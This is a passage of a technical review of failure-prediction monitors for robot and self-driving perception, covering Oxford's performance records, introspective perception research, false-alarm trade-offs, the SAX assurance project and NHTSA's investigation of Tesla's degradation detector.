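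LOC can give advance warning because it doesn't use the live image. The car could list the difficult parts of a route before setting off, and Gurău and colleagues imagined operators using such lists to schedule fleets. APP is more accurate, but it has to match the live image first, so its prediction comes only where the detector is about to run. A compromise, similar to path memory, would be to find the stored drives that match the road here and look up their records for the next few hundred metres. Gurău and colleagues left combining appearance with advance warning to future work.

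The decisions also changed far too often. With MS-CNN and a decision threshold of 0.7, the car kept to one decision for an average of 1 m, or about 0.07 seconds at 30 mph. The longest stretch on which it correctly predicted the detector's performance was 55 m, or about 4 seconds of driving at that speed, and the longest on which it was wrong was 30 m. Gurău and colleagues acknowledged that such frequent switching would be highly inconvenient in practice, but did not try to smooth the decisions.

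Smoothing would stop the flicker, but it wouldn't produce a useful handover, because the definition of failure ignores how much an error matters. Mistaking a bike rack for a pedestrian counts the same as missing a child in the road. Missing someone in a single image also counts, although a tracker that has followed them for two seconds can easily fill the gap. A 200 m stretch contains more than 200 images and will almost always include a failure, so a car that waited for a stretch without one would almost never offer to drive.

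A more sensible event to count would be missing a person in the car's path for, say, half a second. But such events are rare, and the record needs observations at each place. If the car makes one observation per visit, then after eight faultless visits the success rate has a Beta(9, 1) distribution, and one can be 95% confident only that it is above 72%. Counting every small error provides enough data, but about errors that a driver doesn't need to know about.

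Gurău and colleagues suggested that the car could also use the record to adjust its detector. If the record kept false positives and misses separate, the car could raise or lower the detector's threshold at a particular place or switch to a detector trained for that place. Hawke, Gurău and others at Oxford had already taken a step in that direction with a program that used knowledge of the scene to pick out false positives automatically, then retrained the detector on them before the next drive along the same route. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, a survey by Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), describes this work. For the bike rack, retraining is surely better than handing over to the driver every morning.

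### Recognising trouble from the image

Rahman and colleagues distinguish monitors that rely on experience of a place from monitors that learn from past failures in any location. The second kind learns what a difficult image looks like, so it does not need an earlier visit to the place.

In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues built a failure predictor at Carnegie Mellon University for a small drone that flew through a forest with a single forward camera. The drone's vision system estimated the distance to the trees, and a planner then chose among 78 short flight paths. To get training labels, the researchers mounted a stereo camera alongside and measured what share of the paths the vision system had correctly judged safe or unsafe. They collected 60,000 images in summer and winter and trained a neural network to predict that score from the single camera's images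 and the motion between frames.

When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following its plan and shifted sideways, up or down, without rotating, for about three seconds until the images improved. At 1.5 m/s, it flew more than 1,000 m on average without a crash, and the monitor helped more where the trees were dense. The monitor flagged overexposed images, fast rotations and an open field unlike anything in its training data.

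Daftry and colleagues compared their network with the vision system's own estimate of its uncertainty. If the drone discards the images rated least reliable, the error on the rest should fall, and it fell further when the ratings came from their network. They also tried two other methods of estimating distance. The least accurate method's own uncertainty estimate was hardly better than chance. They suggested combining the two signals where a robot has enough computing power for both.

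Rabiee and Biswas (2023), at the University of Texas at Austin, automated the labelling in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*. A robot can collect examples of its own errors by comparing its cheap sensor with a better one that is only sometimes available, such as a depth camera that works indoors, or by comparing an early estimate with the better one it has after seeing more of the scene. The Milton Keynes laser provided a similar reference for the performance records. Rabiee and Biswas add that a fleet could fit the expensive sensor to only a few of its robots.

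They applied the idea to ORB-SLAM, a program that builds a map while it localises. Their network predicts which parts of an image will give unreliable landmarks, and the program gives those landmarks less weight. On more than 7 km of difficult driving around a campus, the average distance between tracking failures rose from 357 m to 621 m. The network learned that the robot's own shadow, reflections and lens glare give unreliable landmarks, though nobody had listed them. On the much easier KITTI recordings, the method made no difference to the error in position. It made things worse in two simulated runs with fast turns, because the program discounted so many landmarks that it had too few left.

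Their method does less well against ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout than their conclusions suggest. The comparison used F1 scores to measure how well each method predicted where a stereo network would be wrong by more than 1 m.

| Method | Familiar simulated city | New simulated neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Separate failure predictor | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.72 | 0.72 |
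| Monte Carlo dropout (three runs) | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The ensemble scored as well in the new environment as in the old one, while the separate predictor's score fell somewhat. Rabiee and Biswas prefer a different measure, which scores the probabilities themselves, and by that measure their predictor came first in both environments. It also needs only one extra small network, while the ensemble triples the computation. But the failure predictor is itself a learned model, and it suffers from distribution shift like the model it monitors.

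### Place against appearance

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) contains the most direct criticism of place records. The researchers argue that statistics about places need several visits to every location and cannot be used anywhere else, and that the robot has to fail at a place before it learns to avoid it. They compared a robot that predicts trouble from its camera images with one that counts its past failures on each link of the map. Both robots plan routes that avoid the bad links. The serious failures in the table are those from which a robot could not recover even with human help, such as collisions.

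| Test | Tasks | Tasks completed, image-based | Tasks completed, counting failures | Serious failures avoided, image-based | Serious failures avoided, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| One floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 93% | 60% |

The real-robot numbers are small, but the results are consistent across all three tests. They do not quite settle the value of the Oxford records, because the counting robot learned from its own accidents. Gurău and colleagues scored the detector against a laser, which works while a person is driving, so the car can learn that a place is difficult without hitting anything. Rabiee and colleagues did not test a record of that kind. Their remaining argument, that a record is useless on a new street, is correct.

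Image-based prediction can work in new places, but it needs to have seen similar types of trouble before. Rabiee and colleagues' robot correctly predicted more than 70% of failures in a test environment it had not seen, and most of its errors came from causes that looked unlike those in the training data. They also trained a simpler network to predict navigation failures directly from the camera image. It did about as well as their own method in the familiar environment but much worse in a new one. Their method did better there because it first predicted which patches of the image would cause errors in the depth estimate, and only then whether the robot would get into trouble.

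After a few drives, a place record will show that a detector fails at a particular junction, even if nobody can identify why. Both kinds of predictor go out of date when engineers update the detector. Rabiee and Biswas recommend fine-tuning the failure predictor after each update. An operator that has kept the images and laser scans could update a place record by replaying them through the new detector.

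The two approaches also combine easily, and Rabiee and colleagues' robot in fact did combine them. For each link on the map it kept a probability of failure, starting from a low value, and updated it on every pass. With $p_t$ as the prediction from the images on pass $t$ and $p_0$ as the starting value, the log-odds $l_t$ of failure are

$$l_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + l_{t-1} - l_0, \qquad l_0 = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

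Suppose the starting value is 5% and the prediction from the camera is a 30% chance of failure. After one pass the estimate is 30%. If the prediction is 30% again on the next pass, the estimate rises to 78%, because the formula counts the second look as independent evidence. But a second look at the same glass door in the same light adds little new evidence. The Beta records have the same independence problem, and here it would make the robot avoid places too soon. A robot loses little by avoiding a corridor unnecessarily when there is another one, but a car with only one road to work has no alternative route.

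In *Compensating for Context by Learning Local Models of Perception Performance*, Hu and Kantor (2018) predicted failures of visual odometry on a ground robot from observations made in similar contexts, defined by features such as the geometry and appearance of the surroundings. Like Dequaire and colleagues' envelope model, their method can apply experience from one place to another that resembles it.

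### How well failure predictors work now

More recent predictors mostly use the image or the network's internal signals rather than the place, and their designers define failure more carefully. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts only whether a detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal features with a description of the whole image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. Training makes the two match when the detector has found everyone and differ when it has missed someone. For unusual inputs the two should be unrelated, which the monitor treats as a mismatch, so it raises an alarm by default.

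On everyday photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. On the photographs that the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%, with a threshold set to turn away 5% of the images in which the detector had missed nobody. Methods that look for unfamiliar images instead of failures reached only about 65%, which agrees with the finding that the detector doesn't necessarily fail on unfamiliar images. On cartoons, sketches, tattoos and other unusual images, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%, and on photographs of bad weather from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the monitor reaches about 85% on new kinds of image as well, but their own results contradict this. The score also ignores how many images the monitor turns away in total, so a monitor that rejected every crowded street would score well but be little use to a car in town.

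*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) defines failure in a way that suits a car better than the other definitions here. Its monitor checks whether a laser-based detector has missed a road user in a corridor reaching 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. The detector did so in 15% of the test frames. The monitor summarises the network's internal signals over four frames, because occlusion and sparse returns build up gradually.

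The monitor had a 0.70 chance of ranking a frame with a miss above a frame without one, compared with 0.69 for a monitor that saw one frame at a time. To catch 95% of the misses, it raised false alarms on 76% of the good frames. Catching 80% meant false alarms on 50%, and at that setting only about one alarm in five was real. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, at 0.44. That makes sense, because a missed object often has no score, and the busy frames where misses happen also contain many objects the detector is sure about. Yatbaz and colleagues describe the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, not a safety mechanism in its own right.

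They also tested how well it could predict future misses. Predicting a miss 1.5 seconds in advance was nearly as easy as detecting a current one, but at 2.5 seconds the score fell to 0.67. Some of this performance may arise because an object hidden now is probably still hidden a second later. Even with 2.5 seconds of warning, a car at 30 mph covers only about 34 m.

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) got further by predicting disengagements, when a person has to take over from a self-driving system. Kuhn, working at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, trained a program on recordings of earlier disengagements. Using camera images, the car's motion and its planned path, it predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with false alarms on fewer than 15% of the uneventful sequences. A slow driver needs about twice that long to take over. The false alarms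 would also be a nuisance, because if one sequence in a thousand ended in a disengagement, a 15% rate would mean around 170 false alarms for each correct one.

None of these three monitors uses a record of past performance on the same street. Such a record might help with both problems because it is available before the car arrives. For example, it could be used to make the monitor more sensitive at a junction where performance has been poor and less sensitive elsewhere.

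### Predictors with guarantees

All the error rates so far come from tests, and a test covers only what happened in it. Farid, Snyder and colleagues, in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained predictors whose error rates have a proven upper limit in new environments. Their method builds on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a learned model by its training error plus a penalty. In one standard form, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

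$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\hat R$ is the average error over $N$ training environments and $R$ is the expected error in a new one. KL measures how far training moved the model from where it started, so a model that had to contort itself to fit the data gets a bigger penalty. With 1,000 environments, a KL of 10 and $\delta$ at 1%, the penalty is about 0.10, and a training error of 5% supports a guarantee of just under 15%. With 100 environments, the penalty is about 0.30.

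Farid and colleagues proved separate bounds on the rates of missed failures and false alarms, so a designer can trade one against the other. They tested the predictors on a drone navigating by camera and a robot arm grasping objects, and the measured error rates were close to the bounds. The guarantee holds only if new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. A predictor trained on streets in summer therefore has no guarantee in snow, which is the kind of change the Oxford group set out to handle.

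*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor for robots that learn their movements. It raises an alarm when the robot's actions become erratic or when a model that interprets video detects that the task isn't progressing. Sentinel has no formal guarantees, because calibrating it to provide them would require recordings of failed runs as well as successful ones. It detects failures as they happen but doesn't predict them.

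A car can also correct its perception instead of handing over control. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a program learns from data which true situations could have produced each output of a perception system, and uses this to correct the output while the car drives. A simulated car finished all 54 test scenarios safely with perfect information, but only 9 with its learned perception. With the correction, it finished 33 of the other 45 safely. The remaining 12 still ended unsafely because the true situation fell outside the range the program had learned, which the safety proof had assumed would not happen.

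## Judging whether failure prediction makes a robot safe

Anyone who puts a failure predictor in a vehicle needs a reason to believe that people will be safer for it, and a good test score is only part of that reason. The Oxford papers don't lay the reasoning out formally, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Perception will sometimes fail in service, however carefully engineers test it beforehand.
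2. A program can predict some of those failures.
3. The robot has something safer to do when it expects a failure, such as slowing, stopping or asking a person for help.
4. The predictor still works in the cases where the detector doesn't.

If all four are true, a robot with the predictor should do less harm than the same robot without it.

### Perception will fail in service

Gurău and colleagues start from the premise that nobody can formally verify, before deployment, that a system that learns from data will behave as expected. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A pedestrian detector has no usable specification, because nobody can define in pixel values what a pedestrian looks like. Researchers have proved narrower properties of neural networks, but Rahman and colleagues concluded in 2021 that most of the methods did not scale to the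 large networks robots use.

Testing fills only part of the gap. Developers usually split one dataset into training and test images, so a good test score mostly shows that the network works on images similar to those it was trained on.

Perception might still become so good that nobody needs a failure predictor, but showing that it has would take a great deal of driving. To be 95% confident that dangerous failures happen less than once in 100 million miles, an operator must drive about 300 million miles without one, and each software update weakens the evidence gathered with earlier versions. This is the firmest of the four premises.

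### Predicting some failures

Perception errors cluster in particular conditions. Rahman and colleagues cite Hecker and others, who argued that a car's vision system fails mostly in heavy traffic, at complex junctions, and in bad weather or light. A predictor can learn patterns like these. The Oxford group's use of performance records similarly assumes that errors cluster in particular places.

Failures that look like successes, such as when a classifier confidently mistakes a speed-limit sign for a no-lorries sign, are much harder to predict. Grimmett and colleagues acknowledged that their stop-or-go rule works only if the classifier assigns middling probabilities to most of its mistakes.

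A predictor that catches only half the failures still removes half the harm if the robot would be driving anyway. Suppose an operator already runs delivery robots in clear weather and adds a predictor. Every failure it catches is a gain. But if the operator then sends the robots out in fog because they now have a predictor, the failures it misses there are new ones that the predictor helped to cause.

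Oxford's autonomy on offer works in this second way. The car drives itself because the predictor has not predicted a failure, and the person stops watching the road. The relevant comparison is therefore with a human driver on the same stretch. A car with a predictor could easily be safer than the same car without one and still be less safe than the person it replaced.

### Predictors that fail along with the detector

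Gurău and colleagues kept their predictor separate from the detector, which they treated as a black box. But separate programs can still have the same weakness if they learned from the same images or depend on the same camera. How much a predictor has in common with the detector depends on where the predictor gets its information. The table assumes the detector uses a camera.

| Source of the warning | What it shares with the detector | A failure it would probably miss |
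|---|---|---|
| The detector's own confidence | everything | a pedestrian missed with high confidence |
| A second network that sees the same image | the camera, and often the training images | an object unlike anything in either network's training |
| Comparing two cameras, or successive frames | the type of sensor and the detector itself | an object that the detector misses in every view |
| A laser or radar | the weather and the moment | an object that neither sensor picks up |
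| A record of earlier drives | the detector, but none of today's data | anything new today, such as roadworks |

The comparisons in the third and fourth rows come from programs that Rahman and colleagues survey. Ramanagopal and others look for objects that a detector finds in one camera of a stereo pair and misses in the other, or that vanish for a frame or two. Zhou and others locate the edges of the road by laser and use them to check a network that labels the road in camera images. Low sun can make both cameras of a stereo pair fail but leaves the laser working.

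None of these sources is fully independent, so combining several is better than relying on one. Engineers also have to measure the overlap instead of assuming there is none. A predictor that is right on 98% of ordinary scenes may do far worse on scenes where the detector has failed, and only those scenes count towards the premise.

### When stopping is not safe

In the stop-or-go rule, an unnecessary stop costs 1 and hitting an obstacle costs $L$. The low cost of stopping suits a quiet street. On a motorway, a car that halts in a live lane may get hit from behind. If an unnecessary stop costs $C$ instead, the car should go whenever

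$$p < \frac{C}{C+L}$$

where $p$ is the probability of an obstacle. With $L$ at 1,000 and $C$ at 1, the limit is 0.1%. With $C$ at 100, it rises to about 9%, so the car would carry on with a one-in-twelve chance of something in its way. Both options are bad, and the car needs a third.

The obvious alternative is to slow down. Suppose slowing has a loss of 5 if the road is clear and 100 if there is an obstacle, since the car may see it in time or hit it more gently. At a 2% chance of an obstacle, the expected loss is 20 for going on, 98 for stopping and about 7 for slowing. These figures are invented, but they show that much of a warning's value depends on what the car can do in response.

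Stationary cars can cause fatal crashes. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported two in the United States in which Teslas had stopped in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped, which may have had nothing to do with a failure monitor.

An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the role of the fallback more clearly. A car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and began to pull over, its standard response, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, but the software selected it using the same faulty perception that had made a fallback necessary.

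A robot that asks for help may not get it in time. Gurău and colleagues assumed that a human takes over and performs the task reliably, but even a driver in the seat can be slow to take over, and a driverless taxi has to ask someone outside the car. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some asked remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that answers came late, and the waiting taxis added to the congestion. An operator that plans for one car needing help at a time will have too few people on duty when a storm or a power cut leaves the whole fleet needing help.

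Rahman and colleagues list another fallback, switching to a simpler system that can do less but is safe. This avoids waiting for a human and the danger of a sudden stop, but somebody has to build the simpler system and show that it works in the conditions where the main one failed.

### Good perception and bad driving

A car can be unsafe even when its perception is working well. It can detect a cyclist perfectly, expect her to carry straight on, and hit her when she swerves round a pothole, and a perception monitor would not detect a failure. Performance records allow the car only two states. Either perception is failing, or it is performing well and "the robot presents no risk". Gurău and colleagues, who wrote those words, meant this as a simplification for choosing between two actions, but it is false as a claim about safety.

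One can answer that a perception monitor is only meant to cover perception, and that the rest of the car needs its own evidence. This is fair as long as the operator collects that evidence and doesn't treat a reassuring perception score as a substitute for it.

The alternative is to monitor the driving as a whole. Kuhn's program for predicting disengagements covered bad decisions as well as bad sensing. Rahman and colleagues describe a simulator study by Michelmore and others of a network that drives the car directly from sensor data. The study found that one measure of the network's uncertainty was a promising sign of an approaching crash. Such monitors cover more kinds of failure, but they give an engineer less information about what went wrong.

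### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a predictor that meets all these objections has to cope with the rarity of real failures. Imagine a detector that misses something important in 1 scene out of 1,000. A predictor catches 95% of those misses and raises a false alarm on 2% of the scenes where nothing is wrong. Over 100,000 scenes, the results are:

| | Detector missed something | Detector missed nothing | Total |
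|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are needed, or about 1 in 22. If each scene lasts ten seconds, the 100,000 scenes take about 280 hours. The driver then gets an alarm every eight minutes but a needed one only about every three hours, and will probably have stopped paying attention by then. Five misses trigger no alarm.

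Whether the car is safer depends on the danger of responding to an alarm. Let $m$ be the chance that an unflagged miss causes a crash, and $s$ the chance that the fallback does. Without the predictor, the car expects $100m$ crashes. With it, the car expects $5m + 2{,}093s$. The predictor therefore helps only if

$$s < \frac{95}{2{,}093}\,m \approx 0.045\,m$$

so the fallback has to be at least 22 times less dangerous than a miss. If one miss in ten causes a crash, the fallback must cause fewer than one crash in about 220 uses. Easing off the accelerator passes that test without difficulty. Stopping dead on a motorway might not.

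A better detector makes this harder. If the detector misses something in only 1 scene out of 10,000 and the predictor stays the same, about 10 of the 2,009 alarms are needed, and the fallback has to be more than 200 times less dangerous than a miss for the predictor to make the car safer. A predictor that once made a car safer can therefore make it more dangerous after the detector improves.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more misses unflagged. If the predictor caught 80% of misses and raised false alarms on only 0.2% of good scenes, it would raise about 280 alarms, 80 of them for real misses. That many alarms would be much easier to handle, but 20 misses would go unflagged instead of 5.

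The 95% catch rate can also fall when the robot encounters kinds of object missing from the predictor's training data. Suppose that 20 of the 100 misses involve such objects and the predictor catches only half of those. If it still catches 95% of the other 80, it catches 86 in total and leaves 14 unflagged, nearly three times the 5 that a 95% rate would leave. Measuring the rate is laborious, because somebody has to check all 100,000 scenes to find the 100 misses. Even then, if the predictor flags 95 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 89% and 98%.

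Actual monitors, such as the one that Yatbaz and colleagues tested, have fallen well short of these invented figures.

### Sense-Assess-eXplain

Oxford's most direct attempt to turn this research into evidence of safety was a project called Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX), led by Lars Kunze of the Oxford Robotics Institute. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the University of York and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, supported it. Gadd, De Martini and colleagues (2020) set out the plan in *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)*, which was that a vehicle should sense its surroundings in bad conditions, assess how well it is doing so, and explain its decisions to the people who use, develop or audit it.

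They illustrated this with an imagined drive. A vehicle is crossing unfamiliar country when heavy rain starts and its camera-based localisation gets worse. Microphones pick up the change in the road surface, and a weather service confirms the rain. The vehicle switches its localisation from camera to radar and slows down. It tells the driver that it slowed because of the rain and the slippery surface, and gives an engineer the technical explanation that a 5% drop in camera localisation triggered the switch.

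The vehicle in this example switches to a sensor that works in rain instead of stopping or calling for help, which avoids most of the trouble with fallbacks. But it first has to detect the 5% drop, and on the road it has no ground truth to measure the drop against. It would have to rely on signs such as the number of matched landmarks, and these can look normal even when the localiser is lost.

The group's assessment research built on its earlier ideas, including localisation envelopes and performance records. Gadd and colleagues planned to use such predictions to choose the best sensor for each place and type of weather.

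The team collected data by driving a Jaguar Land Rover through rural and off-road England, on highways, country lanes, mud paths and cobbles. It carried cameras, lasers, satellite positioning and a scanning radar, with microphones in the wheel arches. The team added satellite images and weather reports for the same times. Accurate satellite positioning is hard to get among trees, so on some off-road trials they tracked the vehicle with a Leica surveying instrument that follows a target.

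According to the University of York's *Sense-Assess-Explain (SAX)* page, the project released a large dataset with hand-made labels for odometry, localisation, segmentation and object detection. The team developed ways to assess a perception system and switch to another model or sensor when it degrades. They concluded that scanning radar can rival cameras and lasers in all the main tasks of autonomous driving. The project's papers include *Fool Me Once*, so the group's work on out-of-distribution detection became part of an assurance project.

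The work on explanations went furthest in a new direction. The team worked out what users, developers and regulators each need from an explanation, and wrote programs that generate explanations in ordinary language from driving data. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York expects these to help developers analyse a vehicle's behaviour and assure its safety.

Explanations help investigators after something has gone wrong, but they are weaker as a safeguard because an explanation generated from the car's own perception repeats any mistakes in that perception. If the car mistakes a mattress for tarmac, its explanation for keeping its speed will be that the road was clear. The project also aimed to build trust, and people who trust a car more may watch it less, which is good only if the car deserves that trust.

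York's summary gives no figure for how often the vehicle assessed itself correctly, or for how much safer the switching made it. Gadd and colleagues had listed safety arguments for machine learning, probabilistic guarantees and "dealing with the unknown" among the issues still pending or outside the project's scope. The four premises depend on these issues.

The project had some effect on assurance practice. York lists several parts of its Body of Knowledge, the programme's guidance for developers, as containing guidance from SAX, including those on sensing requirements, change during operation and controlling deviations from required behaviour. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy credits the project with "enabling a far greater focus on safety" at the Oxford institute, but York is not a neutral judge because it helped run the programme that funded the project.

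The same programme later published a method for building a safety case for an autonomous system in a complex environment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes the method as the first to define the process in detail. A failure predictor would support one part of the argument, with separate evidence for the fallback, the planner and the limits on where the vehicle may drive.

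### Rules on degraded sensing

Safety standards already treat dazzled or fogged sensors as a hazard. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs when nothing in the car is broken, for example when a camera fails to see a lorry against low sun. Developers who follow it must look for the conditions that trigger such failures and reduce the number still undiscovered. A failure predictor helps with the known conditions but does much less about the undiscovered ones.

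United Nations Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, is more specific. Such a system must detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and respond, for example by slowing down or handing control back. When it requests a handover, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop the car. Some drivers need 15 seconds, but the rule still requires manufacturers to build cars that can keep driving for a while after their own warning.

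### Tesla's degradation detector

The fullest public examination of a failure monitor in ordinary cars is the investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). FSD steers and brakes by itself, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, after four reports of crashes in poor visibility, to find out whether FSD could detect that its cameras were impaired and whether it warned the driver.

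NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) recounts that Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. Tesla developed a degradation detection system at that time and sent it to cars as a software update. The system is a failure monitor in the Oxford sense, though NHTSA's account doesn't mention the Oxford work. Tesla started on an improved version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023.

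NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an Engineering Analysis on 18 March 2026, after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine. The Engineering Analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from 2.4 million.

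In several crashes identified in Tesla's responses, the monitor missed the poor visibility or warned too late, and FSD also lost track of the vehicle in front or never detected it. The monitor and FSD both relied on the cameras, so they could have shared blind spots, with glare or dust making both fail at once.

Nine crashes can't show how good the monitor is overall, because they leave out every time a driver was warned and took over in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting.

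In July 2026 NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requested figures from Tesla that would settle much of this: the number of misses caught, misses not caught, false alarms and correct silences for two versions of the monitor, along with the threshold that triggers each. Tesla also had to state which conditions the system can't recognise, and how long after first seeing an obscured road it takes to recognise the problem, alert the driver and disengage.

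At 60 mph a car covers about 27 m a second, so it reaches a fog bank 100 m ahead in less than four seconds. A monitor that warns only after its cameras have degraded will be too late for a driver who is slow to take over, however accurate it is. An FSD driver should already be watching the road and need less time. But the agency noted that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions were beyond the system's capabilities, or that they were responsible for taking over.

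NHTSA also asked Tesla about the trade-off between false alarms and misses. It requested details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, including any effect on the number of misses. It also asked why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert makes some sense if most alerts are false, but it also makes the real ones easier to miss.

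The letter also lists 15 public statements about FSD, mostly by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks Tesla whether each matches what the system can do. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which gives a driver who believes him little reason to act on a yellow warning.

The agency gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply, then extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The extension covered the questions on individual crashes, driver alerts and reducing false alarms, but not the one on the monitor's error counts. An Engineering Analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek (2026).
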